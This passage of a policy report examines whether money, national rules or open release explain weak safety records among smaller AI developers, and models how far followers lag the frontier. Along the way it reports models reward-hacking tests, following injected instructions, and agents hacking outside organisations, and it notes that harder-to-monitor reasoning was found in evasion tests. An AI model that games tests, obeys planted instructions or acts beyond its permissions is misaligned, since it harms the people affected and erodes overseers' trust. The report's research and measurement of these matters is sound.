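
### Does money explain the differences?

Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason smaller developers fall short on safety standards, because some of them also skip steps that cost little. DeepSeek and Mistral ignored the survey, although answering its 35 questions takes a few people a few days. Neither they nor Z.ai had published a safety framework, which requires no chips to write. Mistral could borrow $830 million for chips, so it could presumably have paid someone to write a framework. Alibaba and xAI, which are far richer, ignored the survey too.

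Basic testing is also fairly cheap. CAISI gets $10 million a year, less than 5% of what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. It tests models from several companies with that money, and its report on GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the model's release. Z.ai could afford a similar programme, though it would have to build or borrow the tests and hire people to run them. This would be harder for Arcee to afford, because $10 million would have been half its budget for four models.

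The index also allows some rough comparisons between companies that are alike in some ways and not in others.

| Companies | What they have in common | Main difference | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI | American law, huge compute budgets | Their own choices | 2.66 and 0.65 |
| Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | Chinese law, open-weight models | Alibaba is far richer | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek | Chinese law, open-weight models | Z.ai answered the survey | 0.88 and 0.47 |
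| Z.ai and Mistral | Smaller budgets, open-weight models | Chinese or European law | 0.88 and 0.33 |

xAI, one of the five companies with the most compute, is the clearest case of a rich developer with a weak safety record. The experts found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. xAI has a framework with risk thresholds, but nothing in the framework ties release decisions to whether a threshold is crossed. A lack of money can't explain that gap, because xAI is missing a rule and someone with the authority to apply it.

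Four pairs chosen from nine companies can't measure how much money matters, and each pair differs in more ways than the table shows. But the same company can also get richer without scoring better. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, and its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, its grade slipped from D to D-. (The institute had added two indicators and a new expert in the meantime, which may account for so small a change.)

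Tests of how models behave show a similar pattern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's best model did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, but so was one from Nvidia, a wealthy company.

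Another of Gray Swan's tests hides malicious instructions in the material that a model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following them 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Yet a different Google model had one of the worst results on reward hacking. A developer's priorities for a given model seem to matter at least as much as the developer's total budget.

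No smaller developer in the index has a strong safety record. The closest example is Anthropic in 2022, which was small then and held back the first Claude. Ai2 publishes its training data and code on a modest budget, but the index doesn't cover it, and openness about data doesn't show that a model is safe.

Money probably determines whether a developer can turn a poor record into a good one. The three highest-scoring companies all have teams that run many dangerous-capability tests, a fixed cost that a company of 30 people would struggle to pay. But a lack of money doesn't explain why a company with hundreds of millions of dollars publishes almost nothing.

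### National rules and open release

National rules also only partly explain the rankings. Mistral came last even though it is subject to the European Union's AI Act. However, the Commission couldn't fine AI developers until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral's largest model at the time, Large 3, may also have fallen below the Act's compute threshold for stricter duties, since it used about 6×10²⁴ FLOP if its final training run took 90 days.

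Safety frameworks are the clearest exception. All five American companies had published one and the other four hadn't, including Alibaba, which could easily have afforded to. California now requires large developers to publish a framework. Chinese companies follow a different system of binding rules and technical standards, and the institute gave its experts a guide to it so they wouldn't judge those companies by Western habits alone. The experts still thought Z.ai's grade mostly reflected the rules it works under rather than its own leadership on safety.

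A developer that releases a model openly loses some safeguards, however much it spends. It can no longer ban users who misuse the model, and users can remove the model's refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

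Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged some of the work as an attack. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

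A developer that publishes a model's weights can still test the model first, write a safety framework, and train the model to behave well by default. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that a business running an open model on its own machines needs it to have "reasonable alignment built in". This is partly possible, since none of CAISI's known takeover attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterward.

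Some of the differences therefore depend on how willing developers are to meet the standards. The same is true of some failures at the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have plenty of money, but all four have weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some of them say that what they do will depend on their competitors.

### Are the ratings fair?

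According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit the way it develops AI. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which nobody can guarantee for a downloadable model. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and earned a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

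Two other indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, neither of which is a safety practice. If the experts weighted every indicator equally, these two would make up a fifth of one area, or a thirtieth of the overall score. Full marks on both would then add at most 0.14 points, enough to bring Mistral level with DeepSeek but not with xAI.

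A more serious complaint is that the index gives companies more credit for documents than for results. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from the two top-rated companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, hacked into outside organisations. These break-ins became public only after the institute had finished collecting evidence, but they show that a company can have a detailed framework and still lose control of its models.

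The index also relies mostly on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or assess how well they protect their model weights. A company that does good safety work but doesn't publish it will score badly. In Europe, for example, a developer may have given the regulator a safety framework that the public can't see.

The ranking changes somewhat in the current-harms area, which relies heavily on how models perform in safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba overtake Meta there, but DeepSeek and Mistral stay near the bottom and Anthropic stays at the top. In Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Good documents seem to go with safe behaviour often enough for the index to be useful, though they don't guarantee it.

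Smaller developers can also argue that less capable models need fewer precautions. Tests of Kimi K3 partly support this argument, because the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts. A developer with a weak model can reasonably skip the most expensive trials.

The argument is less convincing for the best open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, and anyone can keep a copy of its weights permanently. A developer also can't tell from general benchmarks whether its model is weak in a particular dangerous area. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on two of CAISI's maths tests but did much worse at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai would have had to run the hacking tests to find that out.

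## Which strategies hold up as training costs rise?

A smaller developer falls further behind when the cost of a frontier training run grows faster than its own budget. But the time it needs to catch up grows much more slowly than the cost gap. Under plausible assumptions, a gap five times as wide roughly doubles that time.

### A simple model of lag

Suppose a frontier run costs $R$ times what a developer can spend on a run of its own. Each year the cost of reaching that same level of capability falls by a factor $g$, because chips get cheaper and methods improve, and the developer's budget grows by a factor $b$. The developer can match today's frontier model after $t$ years, when the falling cost meets the rising budget:

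$$\frac{R}{g^{t}} = b^{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g \times b)}$$

With $R = 5$, $g = 3$ and $b = 2$, the lag is 0.9 years, or about 11 months.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If that continues for three years while a smaller developer's budget doubles each year, the gap widens by a factor of 1.75 a year and $R$ rises to about 27. A developer that started with $200 million for a run would then have $1.6 billion, but its lag would have doubled to about 22 months.

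The value of $g$ matters a lot, and researchers disagree about it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on a broad test of knowledge. They found that methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of about 3.5 a year. The smallest model from a major developer that could reach one fairly low score shrank much faster, by a factor of 50 in about two years.

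Most published estimates count compute, so the table multiplies them by 1.49 to allow for cheaper chips. It keeps $b$ at 2.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in cost ($g$) | Lag now ($R = 5$) | Lag in three years ($R = 27$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, image recognition | 1.7 | 2.5 | 12 months | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, language models | 2.8 | 4.2 | 9 months | 19 months |
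| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | 3.5 | 5.2 | 8 months | 17 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 6 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model at a low score | 7 | 10.5 | 6 months | 13 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic for a developer chasing the frontier, because it tracks a score that the leaders passed in January 2023. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of a model's performance at the top of the range to compute, and they expect developers without access to more of it to fall behind there.

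### Why real followers are closer than this

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. These lags look similar to those in the table, but many of the developers they cover face a spending gap far larger than fivefold. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much on R&D compute as OpenAI. With $g = 4.2$, the formula puts Z.ai 18 months behind, but CAISI found its GLM-5.2 model about level with a model released six months earlier.

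Part of the mismatch comes from two meanings of "behind". In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes a forward-looking gap from a backward-looking one. The forward-looking gap is the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier, and the backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. The formula gives the forward-looking gap, but researchers usually measure the backward-looking one. The earlier calculation for MiniMax, in which compute grew at the frontier's rate, also works for the backward-looking gap. Using it cuts Z.ai's predicted lag from 18 months to 14.

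Copying explains much of the rest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and IFP thinks distillation wins back about half of it. Halving Z.ai's 14 months gives seven, close to what CAISI found. (The close match is partly luck. The spending ratio is old, and IFP had little evidence to work from besides experiments such as the R1 students.)

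The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap, so halving the lag has the same effect as taking the square root of the gap. IFP's estimate therefore implies that distillation makes a 16-fold gap behave like a fourfold one. That fits Epoch AI's rougher guess of severalfold savings.

ChinaTalk argues that followers gain more than this, comparing them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. For instance, they can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less. Its author estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without any such help.

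Two measurement problems make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. First, Epoch AI dates models by public release, but the leading American companies often use a model internally for months before releasing it. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to their lead to account for this delay. Second, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that on shared tests, developers improve most in the areas where they lag, possibly because early gains are easier. A follower can therefore catch up faster on popular tests than on work that no test measures.

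### Ten times today's cost

At a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the cost of a frontier run rises tenfold in about 22 months. A run that costs $1 billion to $5 billion at the start of 2027 would cost $10 billion to $50 billion in late 2028. The table applies that increase to each strategy, starting from $R = 5$ with $g = 3$. The assumptions are invented, and the table mainly shows how much depends on whether a developer's money grows.

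| Strategy | Assumption | Lag now | Lag at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The supplier raises the budget 3.5 times a year | 8 months | 8 months |
| Pooling | Members raise their contributions 20% a year | 15 months | 34 months |
| Efficiency and copying | The budget doubles yearly, and distillation triples what compute achieves | 3 months | 10 months |
| Efficiency without distillation | The budget doubles yearly | 11 months | 18 months |
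| Specialisation | The budget doubles yearly, and the field needs half the compute | 6 months | 13 months |

A partnership works best if the supplier keeps paying, but the supplier's willingness to pay fails first, since it would have to provide ten times as much within two years. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* argues that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can profit whether customers use Claude, an old version of ChatGPT or a cheap open-weight model. If so, they have little need to finance another frontier developer. A developer that does get the money can do nearly any safety research it likes, but the payments it owes leave it less room to pause development.

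In a pooled project, the members' budgets are the first thing to fall behind as training costs rise. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) think almost no state besides the United States and China can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They still favour regional pooling, along with open-weight models and control over the machines that run them, because a country with no alternative can lose its access overnight. For safety, the members could share a test centre and a secure place to run dangerous experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski also say that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model.

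Developers that rely on copying need the leaders to give them access to good outputs. Without distillation, the lag in the table would grow by about eight months for the same spending. These developers could still run public safety tests and repair their models' refusals, and the fixed costs of this work take up a smaller share of their budgets as those budgets grow.

A specialist that modifies other developers' models struggles if good base models become scarce. Open-weight developers face the same rising costs, and they change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had gone back and forth on openness.

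A specialist may not need to keep up with the richest laboratory. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on what the customer values. If performance has a maximum, such as 100% of invoices read correctly, a developer with a fixed budget eventually gets almost as close to it as the richest laboratory, because both benefit from better chips and methods. If the customer wants an agent that can work alone for longer and longer, there is no maximum and the leader stays ahead.

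How much a small gap in accuracy matters depends on how the model is used. A model that gets 98% of tasks right is only 1.9 percentage points behind one that gets 99.9%, but it makes 20 times as many mistakes. That may not matter to a business that checks every answer, but it certainly will to one that lets the model make payments unsupervised.

The market for models that are good enough seems large. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. A narrow product also makes some safety work easier, since the developer can limit which tools and files the model can access.

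### Leaders that use their own models for research

The formula gives leaders and followers the same rate of improvement. Leading laboratories may be able to improve faster because they can use their strongest models for their own research before anyone else has access to them. In April, Epoch AI described the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

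Suppose the leaders' private methods improve by a factor of 4.5 each year, while a follower still gains only the factor of 3 in the example. The effective gap then widens by an extra factor of 1.5 each year. After three years, $R$ is about 90 instead of 27, and the lag is 30 months instead of 22.

Followers can automate their research too. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped to train itself, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against distillation. CNAS worries that copying each generation of American models will help Chinese developers build their own research tools. A follower would still have weaker tools than the leader and fewer chips to run them on.

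### When the strongest models stay private

A leading laboratory that withholds its best model, or hides how the model reasons, takes away much of what a follower could learn from. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk, which reports both figures, doubts that this will end distillation:

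- Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some of them sell their users' conversations as training data.
- Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Students trained on the reconstructions improved a great deal.
- A coding agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer still sees what it did.

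The last of these raises a safety concern because the skills that remain easiest to copy include those needed for hacking and for automating AI research.

It is also unclear how much damage a successful crackdown would do. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that targeted distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but that the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described is very mixed. The blog Interconnected expects independent laboratories to suffer most, since those inside large companies can train on data from the parent company's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic hadn't accused any of the big companies, but ChinaTalk has since described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, which suggests that even rich companies find a rival's outputs useful.

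Hiding a model's full reasoning from those who would copy it also hides it from outside safety researchers. Developers have long read this reasoning to see what a model is doing. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI found in tests of evasion that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Without the full reasoning, outside researchers can't check that finding or tell whether the next model is even harder to monitor.

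A government can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, including outside safety researchers.

### Who can buy the chips?

Money does little for a developer that can't buy or rent chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. The leaders can keep increasing their training compute faster than chip sales grow for a while, by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips. That leaves followers with a smaller share, and they probably pay more for it.

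Chinese developers also face American export controls. In late 2026 the US tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases as a result. The article suggests that these limits and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, up from three to six. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese model scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though a recent change to the index's methods slightly hurt Chinese models.

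The same rules left data centres in the region with spare capacity, so small developers in countries such as Singapore or India may find chips easier to rent. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, which reduces its exposure to the controls but requires rewriting software.

Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on compute and distillation, which it presents as a way to keep democracies ahead of China. The controls can serve that purpose even though they also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

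### Would a slowdown help followers or entrench the leaders?

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all expressed some support. Several smaller companies objected immediately. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst says a blanket slowdown arranged in private would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories that already have the most compute, money and customers. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, the Abu Dhabi developer, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best ones and argued that if everybody stopped, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market.

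Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, told NPR that rivals shut out of a market in this way must either sell themselves to a leader or close. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

The leading companies were losing business to cheap open-weight models at the time, which added to the suspicion. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that these companies had both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought many of the safety concerns were sincere but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

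A follower that keeps working while the leader stops advancing should catch up. The lag formula describes this case, and by its estimate the developer in the first example would catch up in 11 months. But the formula assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate, even though many of the savings come from the leaders' own research.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, allows for this. In his model, the follower's progress is the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader:

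$$\text{progress} = \text{own research} + \delta \times (\text{leader's capability} - \text{follower's capability})$$

where $\delta$ is about 0.11 a month, so the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. At first this accounts for 81% of its progress. As the gap shrinks there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely on its own smaller research budget. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. As in Gan's model of safety budgets, the numbers come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts.

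Much of the dispute comes from people imagining different slowdowns. Smaller developers gain if only the leaders stop, but if everyone stops where they are, the gap remains and Bellamy is right. A rule that capped everyone at the same capability level would let him keep working until he reached it, so the rule's design matters more than whether people call it a freeze.

Limiting the leaders' compute would help followers less than they might hope. Halving the size of the leaders' training runs would cut $R$ in the first example from 5 to 2.5 and shorten the lag by less than five months. Delaying the leaders' releases could even hurt followers. ChinaTalk argues that if US laboratories held models back for an extra six months but kept improving them internally, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

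So far the slowdown has been too small to test any of this. Anthropic's six-week delay applies only to Anthropic, so it doesn't help followers catch up with OpenAI or Google. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the obstacle to a longer slowdown is political. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that the lead should be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels safe, followers may face the export controls and hidden reasoning without getting the slowdown.

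Even a real pause wouldn't guarantee that customers switched to smaller developers. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies use only a fraction of what current models can do, and that a pause would let them catch up. The extra time might help a smaller developer with a cheap model and good service, but it might equally let the leaders tie customers more closely to their products.

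### Is it safer to be behind?

Capabilities improve so fast that a model only moderately behind the frontier can be harmless when the leading models are dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A model 18 months behind would have posed very little risk of that kind of attack, and its developer could have read about the risk before building a model that posed it.

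The rest of the world also gets time to prepare. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026. If he is right, some defenders will have had most of a year to fix the kinds of flaws that Mythos can find. But Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI systems are already finding security holes faster than organisations can close them.

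A follower also has to learn what the leader learned about safety. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's and that the follower starts without the leader's knowledge. Then, if the leader takes 18 months to reach a dangerous level of capability, the follower would have to get there 18 months after the leader to know as much about safety as the leader did on arrival. If it gets there only six months after the leader, it knows two-thirds as much. Being late helps much more when leaders publish their tests, failures and fixes.

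Old safety results can also be misleading. Fogelson and colleagues suggest judging misaligned behaviour by the harm to expect from it, which they write as

$$H = \epsilon\, r^{t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how often a model misbehaves in tests and $r$ is the yearly growth in the harm from each case as models get more capable. Suppose a follower's model misbehaves in 4% of tests one year and 2% the next, while each case does three times as much damage. The test score has improved by half, and the expected harm has risen by half.

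The danger doesn't end when the first company has dealt with it. Fogelson and colleagues expect some capabilities to spread to everyone with a modest budget. Safety would then depend on many developers instead of a handful. Some will publish their weights, and a model that arrives a year after the first can do the same damage wherever nobody used that year to prepare.

A careful follower can use the lag to practise. If its model will match a rival's in 11 months, it can run its dangerous-capability tests on the rival's model now, find out which of its monitors fail, and hire the staff it lacks. It can do this only while the rival sells or publishes a model at that level.
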